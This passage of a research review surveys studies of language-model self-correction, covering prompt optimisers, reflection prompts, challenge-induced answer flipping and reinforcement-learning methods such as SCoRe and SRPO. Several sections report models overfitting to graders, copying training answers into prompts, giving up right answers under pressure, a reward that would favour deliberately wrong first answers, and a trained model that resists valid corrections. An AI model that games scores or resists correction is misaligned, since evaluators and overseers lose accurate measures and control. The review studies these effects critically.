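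Niu and colleagues trained the reflection agent by generating several critiques of the same decision and comparing the revised decisions. A neural network trained on past sales predicted each revision's long-term sales value, and a language model graded the diagnosis, the logic of the plan and the plan's agreement with the rules. The lowest of the three grades identifies the agent to blame, and training favours critiques aimed at that agent.

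| System | Predicted value | Reasoning grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reflection | 0.85 | 9.42 |
| Reflexion | 0.98 | 9.42 |
| RASO without written rules | 1.09 | 9.43 |
| RASO without training | 1.11 | 9.43 |
| RASO | 1.16 | 9.51 |

These offline scores are weak evidence because training rewarded the same two measures. A system can learn to score well with the sales predictor and the grader without selling more. The predictor ranked past decisions well, with a correlation of 0.935 between its scores and later sales, but training may steer the system toward decisions that the predictor gets wrong.

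Niu and colleagues also tested the system in the marketplace for a week against a version without reflection. The share of products that met their targets rose from 10.8% to 11.5%, sales value rose by 1.3% and return on investment rose by 5.8%. This is better evidence, since customers' purchases don't depend on the predictor. But the paper doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of products, and a week is too short to assess long-term planning. The test also didn't include Reflexion, so we can't tell whether assigning blame by role works better than ordinary reflection in a real market.

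### Fitting the benchmark

RASO illustrates a general risk of steering by a score, which is that the score can improve more than the work does. This can happen even if the optimiser never sees the answers. Suppose it tries *k* prompts on *n* validation tasks and keeps the best one. Some prompts will score well by luck, so the winner tends to look better than it is. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the gain to expect if none of the prompts is really better than the original:

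(*σ* / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the original's. In one GEPA run, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.181, luck alone would produce a gain of about 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation, and on new tasks it scored 0.8 points below the original. The formula is rough, because it treats the prompts as independent when each is in fact a revision of another.

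Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA with two recent open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On new competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where a one-line prompt already did well. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from learning the grader's conventions, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. This is useful if users want answers in that form, but it doesn't improve the mathematics. More worryingly, SkillOpt, a similar optimiser, raised Qwen's HotpotQA validation score from 0.62 to 0.78 but lowered its score on new questions from 0.82 to 0.79.

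An optimiser that reads its training tasks can also copy their answers into the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. The training, validation and test questions shared no topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompt raised the score by 0.202 on the 24 validation questions but by only 0.079 on 500 test questions. Nearly half of the prompt's text was a list of training questions with their answers.

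The copied answers didn't explain the gap. They couldn't help much with validation questions on other topics, and the prompt gained only 0.090 even on the training questions. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to the small validation set and a noisy judge, and it did vary widely, from 0.034 to 0.160, when they repeated the search with different random seeds. The gain on test questions was positive all three times and averaged 0.107, so some of what the agent learned carried over. Much of it was simple advice, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it. A version of the prompt with only the general rules kept 57% of the gain, although this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 100 questions.

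The form of the feedback mattered more than its precision. The new prompts gained 0.075 on test questions when the optimiser received separate comments on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims, but lost 0.021 when it received only an overall score. Scoring each answer three times did not raise the gain. Only two searches tested each kind of feedback, but the result fits how GEPA works, because the model has to diagnose what went wrong and a single score doesn't show that.

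Overfitting to a benchmark is harmless when its tasks are the only ones that matter. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately used the same tasks for training and validation when they had GPT-4o write low-level programs for an AMD processor. A fast program that gives correct results is just as useful if the optimiser found it by overfitting. The programs used an average of 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity when the model revised them up to ten times using compiler errors and speed measurements, and 31% with GEPA.

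## Can a model correct its mistakes without outside information?

Most of the clear gains from self-correction so far came when the model had a test, a rule or a score from an outside source. In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether intrinsic self-correction, which uses none of these, worked at all. Later experiments show that its success depends heavily on the task, the model's starting accuracy and the wording of the request.

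### The dispute over early gains

Papers on Reflexion and a similar method, RCI, had reported large improvements on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues asked why a model that could correct an answer wouldn't give the right one in the first place, and retested the methods. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, the harness stopped the model as soon as its answer matched the answer key, while in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

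| Model and task | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised once, no key | Revised twice, no key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA without search | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
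| GPT-4, HotpotQA without search | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

On multiple-choice questions, such as the common-sense ones, the answer key stops the model from changing right answers and also rules out an option each time the model is wrong, so even a random second guess would raise the score. Without the key, GPT-3.5 abandoned so many right answers on these questions that its accuracy fell by half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

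Some of the losses were small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions each in maths and common sense, so its two-point loss on common sense was four questions. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.5 to 3 points lower with each of three review prompts, which is better evidence that revision didn't help than that it did harm. But Llama-2-70B dropped from 62.0% to 36.5% in maths.

Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. Debate scored 83.0% on the maths problems after two rounds and nine responses, while a vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. This comparison didn't test a single model reviewing its own answers. Mirzaei later compared that method with voting and found similar results.

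A third problem was that the prompts for the first draft were weak. On Self-Refine's task of writing a sentence from a list of words, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts. When Huang and colleagues gave clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered that to 75.1.

These models are now several generations old. Zhang (2026) tested 29 newer open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on the same maths benchmark, 20 of 28 on yes-or-no reading questions, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning therefore no longer holds, but revision can still turn right answers into wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which initially got over 92% of the maths problems right, corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right answers to wrong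 ones.

### Finding an error and repairing it

A model may fail to correct an answer because it doesn't see the mistake or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple task, such as sorting words or tracking who holds which object. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of the tasks, and a program marked it for the fifth. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were not subtle.

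GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, correctly identifying the step with the error, or reporting that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, reached at most 24.7%. Checking every step separately had a drawback, because it also led models to wrongly report more errors in correct solutions.

Tyen and colleagues used the true location of each error to test whether PaLM 2 could repair its answers. The model went back to the wrong step, generated a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 0% to 11% of right answers wrong. (A solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step.) Going back to a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of right ones wrong. Knowing the location helped, but PaLM 2 still failed to repair most of its wrong answers.

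Revision can make an accurate model less accurate, even when the model is told exactly where its mistakes are. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at the rates measured on the object-tracking task, revision would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The second figure is rough because it depends on only three answers out of 45 that revision changed from right to wrong.

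A model can also be better at repairing mistakes than at recognising them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own wrong answers to maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as wrong but repaired only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and repaired 29%. A model can evidently fix a mistake it hasn't noticed, probably because working through the problem again sometimes gives a different result.

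Li then had each model guess where its error was and use the guess as a hint. The hints lowered GPT-3.5's repair rate to 15% and Claude's to 13%. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 8 of its 30 errors with hints and 5 without, so the paper's statement that hints hurt all three models is wrong. Li didn't test revision on answers that were already right, so the experiment can't show whether any of these loops would raise accuracy overall.

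Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, found a similar gap in tests of bias and toxicity. After an instruction to avoid stereotypes, Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers to questions about age rose from 59% to 87%, and revision also made its text less toxic. But when the model had to pick the less toxic of two of its own responses, it succeeded less often than it had when revising. The improvement may have come from the instruction, which told the model what a good answer was. If so, the instruction belonged in the first prompt.

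There is less evidence from newer models. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on arithmetic and equations with one inserted error. The model sometimes identified the exact step with the error and sometimes a later one. Finding an inserted error is easier than finding its own mistakes, and neither this work nor Li's shows how well the strongest current models would do on Tyen and colleagues' test.

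### Giving up a right answer under challenge

A request to check an answer can suggest that the answer is wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measures this effect with the FlipFlop experiment. A model answers a classification question, such as whether an argument is valid, and a simulated user challenges the answer without giving a reason. The model then keeps or changes its answer.

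In 67,640 conversations with ten models, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell for all ten, by 17 points on average. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a changed answer was some evidence that the original was wrong. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

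The wording made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered scores by 8 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 23. Scores fell about as much when the user claimed that a teacher had called the answer wrong. These harsher challenges test whether a model gives in to a person as much as whether it can check its work. "Are you sure?" is closer to a reflection prompt, and it still lowered scores.

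The models in this experiment all date from 2023 or earlier, so the 46% can't be used to estimate how often current models change their answers. Zhang ran the closest recent equivalent, using 11 open-weight models and five ways of asking for a revision. Each model started from the same first answers for all five requests. Every request lowered average accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions. The neutral request lowered it least, and requests that pushed harder for a change caused more errors than they corrected. A developer who wants a model to look for mistakes should therefore avoid telling it that it has made some.

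### The self-correction blind spot

Models can also make the opposite error and leave an obvious mistake uncorrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether this happens because the model lacks the knowledge to correct the mistake or because it doesn't use that knowledge. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own unfinished reply. The simplest error was the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Others came from multi-step maths solutions, including real mistakes made by language models.

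Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's "own" error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 50% of the errors in user messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. With thinking mode on, it recovered from 89.4%. So the models often had the knowledge to correct an error but didn't use it. Tsui attributes this to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake.

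The size of the blind spot is easy to misread, for three reasons. First, all of Tsui's test cases contained an error. A cue that made a model doubt everything would score well on them, and the FlipFlop results suggest what such a cue might do to right answers. Second, an error in the user's message gives the model a fresh turn in which to respond, whereas an error in its own reply leaves it in the middle of one. The design can't separate who made the error from where the model resumes, as Tsui acknowledges. (Whether models also favour their own text when they judge it is a separate question.)

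The third reason matters most in practice, because the inserted errors were not the models' own. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a model's work as somebody else's would therefore help it catch some real errors, but it would still miss most of them.

### Reflection inside a reasoning trace

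Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, often with remarks such as "Wait, let me check that". Tsui found that these models had little or no blind spot, and sometimes did slightly better with errors in their own reply than with errors from elsewhere. Measurements of the traces give only limited support to the idea that the models reason well because they catch their mistakes.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. A language model marked each place where a reasoning trace stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers then checked whether each answer matched the previous one and whether it was correct.

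More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Everything after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reflection therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong, unlike in the tests by Huang and colleagues, but accuracy still depended mostly on the first answer.

These figures leave out mistakes that a model fixes before it first states an answer, so in that respect they understate self-correction. They also count reflections rather than errors, so they include reflections on answers that were already right. The models reflected more on easy problems, where they needed checking less, than on hard ones.

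The checking still had some value. Kang and colleagues had a small detector stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated an answer. This cut token use by 30%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the easiest of the five benchmarks, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate more than doubled. The detector may have caused some of the loss by mistaking intermediate results for answers.

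d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for something rarer, a change of strategy partway through a trace. In more than a million traces, mostly from small models during training, such shifts appeared in about 6%. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 28% of the traces with a shift and 66% of those without.

When the researchers compared a smaller Qwen model's attempts at the same maths problem, those with a shift in strategy were still about 8 percentage points less likely to be right, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain the link between shifts and wrong answers. The shifts may not cause the errors, though, since a model may change strategy because the attempt is already failing. The paper provides little evidence about larger reasoning models because it gives two incompatible rates of shifts for DeepSeek-R1,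 at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

The researchers also made the small model reconsider by running each problem again with an added prompt that began with "Wait". Accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and spoiled about 23% of the right ones (23,500), so the gain isn't evidence of good judgment about what to change. When the two rates are equal, accuracy rises if more than half of the original answers were wrong, as they were here.

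### Where a second look helps

Self-correction is most likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles of this kind, known as SAT, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula.

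The table compares these puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The shares of wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong are derived from the outcomes that Stav and colleagues report.

| Model | SAT score | Repaired | Spoiled | Exam score | Repaired | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 35 → 65 | 50% | 6% | 10 → 13 | 10% | 63% |
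| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 → 94 | 74% | 0% | 11 → 14 | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79 → 93 | 68% | 1% | 14 → 20 | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61 → 83 | 57% | 1% | 17 → 24 | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97 → 100 | 100% | 0% | 34 → 35 | 16% | 27% |

On the logic puzzles, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. This self-correction is the strongest evidence here that a model can sometimes judge its own work.

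Exam scores also rose, but for a different reason. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and their scores rose only because they had so few right answers to begin with. The small number of right answers also makes these rates imprecise.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark by how easily an answer could be checked. Revision tended to improve accuracy more on subtasks whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Where there was no clear standard to check against, a model could revise almost automatically. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

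Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with using the same compute for more attempts. On the logic puzzles, a model could also write several solutions and check each one, so the advantage may come from the solutions being easy to check rather than from revision. Their models were newer than those in most of the other experiments, though none was among the strongest of late 2026.

How much revision helps depends on how hard the problem is, as well as how easy the answer is to check. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro forced the small model to reconsider, the gains were larger on the fifth of problems where it had been least certain. This suggests revising only the doubtful answers. Zhang tested the idea by using a small classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer.

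On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with the classifier. On the questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. Choosing a policy (never revise, always revise or use the classifier) separately for each model and task still left accuracy below that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

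## Can training make self-correction reliable?

Prompting a model to reflect can only draw on habits it already has, and Tsui's tests suggest that models often lack the habit of correcting their mistakes. Training can build it. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely.

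What the model learns depends on the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a model can earn it either by correcting mistakes or by getting the first answer right and never changing it. The reward therefore has to distinguish a correction from a right first answer, and it has to penalise revisions that make a right answer wrong. Training must also cover the model's own mistakes, and something outside the model, such as an answer key or a set of tests, has to establish which revisions worked. Ideally, the model would need this check only during training.

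### Rewarding improvement between attempts

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried training a model to copy successful corrections. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered competition maths problems and then tried again without being told whether its first answer was right. All figures are percentages of the 500 test problems.

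| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Copying its own successful repairs | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Copying wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
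| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Every example in the first set of repairs the model was trained to copy began with a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding such examples made it much less likely to change any answer. Training on the paired answers also made the model better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones as training went on.

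Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But with ordinary reinforcement learning, the first and second attempts improved together, and the gap between them didn't grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then barely change it.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent this. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises any drift in the first answer away from the original model's behaviour, so the model has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

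*α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an invented *α* of 2, two right answers earn 2 in total, a repair earns 3 and a spoiled answer earns −1. By this sum, a model would do best to get the first answer wrong on purpose and then fix it. It evidently didn't learn to do so, since its first answers improved to 60.0%.

After SCoRe training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers on the second try, up from about 10%, and changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 30%. Most of the benefit thus came from leaving right answers alone. Kumar and colleagues report a gain of 15.6 points because the second try lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. That 4.4-point increase amounts to 22 more right answers out of 500. The increase was only 2.2 points without the first stage of training,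 and 2.6 without the bonus.

SCoRe also beat a baseline that used the same amount of compute. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while having the model revise 16 answers once each and then voting raised it by 10.5. In Mirzaei's tests of models not trained to self-correct, no method significantly beat voting.

SCoRe trains a model to review its own answers without outside input, which doesn't prepare it to defend correct answers when challenged. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) applied SCoRe to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and both became more accurate. But when a challenger argued against Qwen's answers, Qwen abandoned a right answer in 12.2% of all cases, about as often as before training (10.3%).

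In Abbasloo and Cheng's alternative, the model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, decides whether the argument is valid, and then answers again. Training rewards the model for getting the first answer, the decision and the final answer right. It penalises abandoning a correct answer as heavily as rejecting a valid correction. This training cut the rate at which Qwen abandoned correct answers to 1.0%. When Gemini-3.8-flash argued against the same set of first answers, the trained model's final answer was correct 66.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the untrained model and 51.6% for SCoRe.

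The trained model is also harder to correct. In a larger test with 17 challengers, Qwen accepted a right challenge only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. It kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%, and its overall accuracy rose by 12.3 points. A developer who pairs such an agent with a very reliable supervisor should check that the agent still accepts the supervisor's corrections.

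### Recovering from faulty tools

Agents on long tasks also have to cope with tools that time out or return errors. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained Qwen3-8B for this in five steps:

1. They collected 24,510 error messages from real runs and sorted them into eight types.
2. They built 557 simulated services, each with a database, tools and programs that check whether a task is complete, and randomly replaced some tool results with errors of these types.
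3. Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 rules for recovery.
4. The agent tried failed tasks again with the relevant rule in its prompt. It continued from just before the first mistake, started over, or received a correction from a simulated user. The researchers kept only the attempts that a verifier confirmed as successful, deleted the rule from each and fine-tuned the agent on the rest.
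5. The agent then practised through reinforcement learning, with faults in a minority of runs. Training also favoured the choices that the agent would have been more likely to make with the rule in its prompt.

Because some continuations start just before the first mistake, they may teach the agent to avoid errors as much as to recover from them.

Dong and colleagues tested the agent on five tool-use benchmarks and on two sets of tasks with faults added to the tools' results or the user's messages. One set covers customer service (τ²-Bench) and the other covers everyday services such as deliveries and travel (VitaBench). Every system in the table uses Qwen3-8B.

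| System | Five benchmarks | Customer service with faults | Everyday services with faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 40.2 | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 23.3 | 4.0 |
| EnvScaler (trained in simulated environments) | 50.9 | 27.1 | 9.3 |
| NoisyAgent (trained with faults) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 14.2 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 45.9 | 12.3 |

Agent-Reflex did best on two of the three measures, but NoisyAgent, which learned from faults without written rules, did better on everyday services. Much of Agent-Reflex's lead on the faulty customer-service tasks comes from being a better agent in general. It already scored 62.1 on those tasks without faults, and 38.4 when tools failed. It therefore kept 62% of its score, compared with 54% for the untrained model and 75% for GPT-5.2.

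The attempts that continued from just before a mistake were the most useful part of the training data. Removing them lowered scores by 4.6 points on customer service and 3.4 on everyday services. Removing the restarts lowered scores by 3.5 and 2.1 points, and removing the user corrections lowered them by 2.9 and 1.4.

### Learning to estimate progress

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first tests prompting on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Asking an agent to estimate its progress before each action lowered its success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% with a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% with GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent estimated its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour for one it had selected.

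Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the prompt included examples of finished runs with progress estimates that the model had written after learning the outcome. When random numbers replaced those estimates, success still rose to 57.8% and 45.3%, so the finished runs themselves accounted for part of the gain.

Their training method, RePro, builds on these hindsight estimates. The agent estimates its progress at each step, and after the run it estimates every step again, now knowing how the run ended. Training rewards completing the task, steps after which the hindsight estimate rises, and agreement between the live and hindsight estimates. If *p*ₜ is the hindsight estimate at step *t*, the rewards for rising estimates add up to

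*β*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + *β*(*p*₃ − *p*₂) + … = *β*(*p*_T − *p*₁)

where *β* sets their size and *T* is the last step. The estimates in between don't change this total, but they do determine which actions get the credit. No part of the reward compares the hindsight estimates directly with the state of the shop, so a model that misreads its own run can still credit the wrong action.

The table gives success rates averaged over the later part of training. The baseline used reinforcement learning and a prompt to estimate progress, but did not reward the estimates. The middle column adds only a penalty for badly formatted output.

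| Task and model | Baseline | Plus format penalty | RePro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.2% | 63.2% | 76.1% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.5% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles), Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 79.2% | 81.6% |

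The gains on WebShop are convincing, and for the two smaller models they held up across three training runs. On ALFWorld with the larger model, the format penalty alone did just as well, and on Sokoban it accounted for most of the gain.

RePro starts with fine-tuning on progress estimates written by DeepSeek-V4. After this step alone, the smallest model produced almost perfectly formatted estimates but completed no WebShop tasks, so it had learned the format of reflection without learning how to act on it. When ordinary reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning, the best scores were 4.7 to 6.6 points below RePro's, which is a fair estimate of how much the hindsight rewards add.

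Ma and colleagues also report that RePro's estimates separate successful runs from failed ones by 6 to 32 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the baseline. But RePro made these estimates after learning the outcome, while the baseline made its own during the run. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a RePro agent can recognise a failing run in time to change course.

### Reflecting in training only

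If reflections help an agent on its next attempt, training may be able to give it that benefit on its first. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this idea, used a second model to repair an agent's failed attempts with feedback from the environment, then trained the agent on the repaired versions. Training a Llama-2 agent only on its own successes raised its ALFWorld score from 8.9% to 37.3%, and adding the repaired attempts raised it by another 14.1 points.

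Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, train on reflections without copying any repaired attempts. The model tries a task, learns the outcome and writes two to five points of advice. It then tries again without the advice. For each token of the new attempt, the reward is

log(probability with the advice) − log(probability without it)

If the advice raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is about 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is about −1.39. The model gets feedback on every token instead of a single reward at the end. After training, the model writes no reflections, so SRPO improves its first attempts rather than teaching it to correct them.

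The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, rewards only the outcome of each attempt.

| Task | GRPO | SCoRe | SRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 68.0% | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| MATH-500 | 72.2% | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | 51.2% | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 63.8% | 76.8% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 22.1% | 23.7% | 31.2% |

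SRPO's lead over GRPO on AIME is less than two problems out of 30, though it appeared in all five training runs. The larger benchmarks are better evidence. SRPO also used about a quarter of GRPO's training computation.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the advice mattered by replacing it during training:

| Advice | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 73.3% | 64.7% |
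| From a larger model | 71.5% | 62.4% |
| The same generic advice for every problem | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Advice written for another problem | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| The model's own, with the words shuffled | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| None | 65.8% | 54.2% |

Advice for the wrong problem was almost worthless, so the gain didn't come from the extra text.

Two senior PhD students rated the quality of 100 of the reflections, half from AIME and half from WebShop. They rated 68–74% as effective, 18–22% as redundant and 8–10% as harmful. For 50 reflections on failed attempts, they found that the model succeeded after reflecting in 26 to 29 cases (52–58%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 40% to 70%.

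This repair rate is weak evidence about intrinsic self-correction. The model had access to the outcome when it wrote its advice, much like Reflexion with an answer key. The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 attempts a plain retry would have fixed, and the sample contained no right answers, so it can't show how often reflection would make a right answer wrong.

### Training a separate critic

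A developer can also train a critic and leave the worker unchanged. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for programming. Its critic, CTRL, reads a program and writes feedback, which a fixed model uses to revise the program. Training rewards the critic if the revision passes the tests, but the critic receives no test results after training.

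Both critic and worker were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The figures are percentages of all problems on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems.

| Feedback | Solved | Repaired | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.9 | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Self-critique with test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Critic after fine-tuning only | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
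| The same critic, three rounds | 15.2 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

The fully trained critic helped as much without test results as an untrained critic did with them. After fine-tuning alone, the critic could tell correct programs from incorrect ones almost as well as after full training, but its advice still broke nearly as many programs as it fixed. Judging a program and giving useful advice on it are evidently different skills, and the critic learned the advice skill only through training that rewarded successful revisions.

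When a team gets a good result, the result alone isn't enough to tell whose contribution helped. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a team in which a "thinker" writes notes for a "solver". The thinker's credit depends on the team's score minus the solver's score without the notes. If the solver succeeds in six tries out of ten with the notes and five without, the notes added 0.1 to the score. The same subtraction would keep a critic from earning credit for work that was already good.

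### Unfamiliar tasks

Some of these skills carry over to new material. After SCoRe trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python problems, the model's second attempt raised its accuracy on another set, HumanEval, from 52.4% to 64.6%. The CTRL critic also raised the CodeContests success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model than the critic, by a relative 23.5%.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that the benefits of critique training transfer from programming to logic puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter model trained both to solve programming problems and to judge solutions scored 4.0 points higher on the puzzles than one trained only to solve programming problems. Training on critiques alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, so critique works better as a supplement to it than as a replacement.

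Abbasloo and Cheng tested their method on nine benchmarks, including maths, code and science. Qwen3-8B's accuracy after a challenge rose on all nine, by 5.9 points on average. When they trained the model against objections unrelated to its answers, the gain was 2.7 points. So nearly half of the benefit may come from exposure to objections of any kind, and the rest from learning to assess their content.

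The training and all these tests used tasks with answers that a program can check. The results provide no evidence about work such as writing a report, where it is hard to tell whether a revision is an improvement.

### When worker and critic learn together

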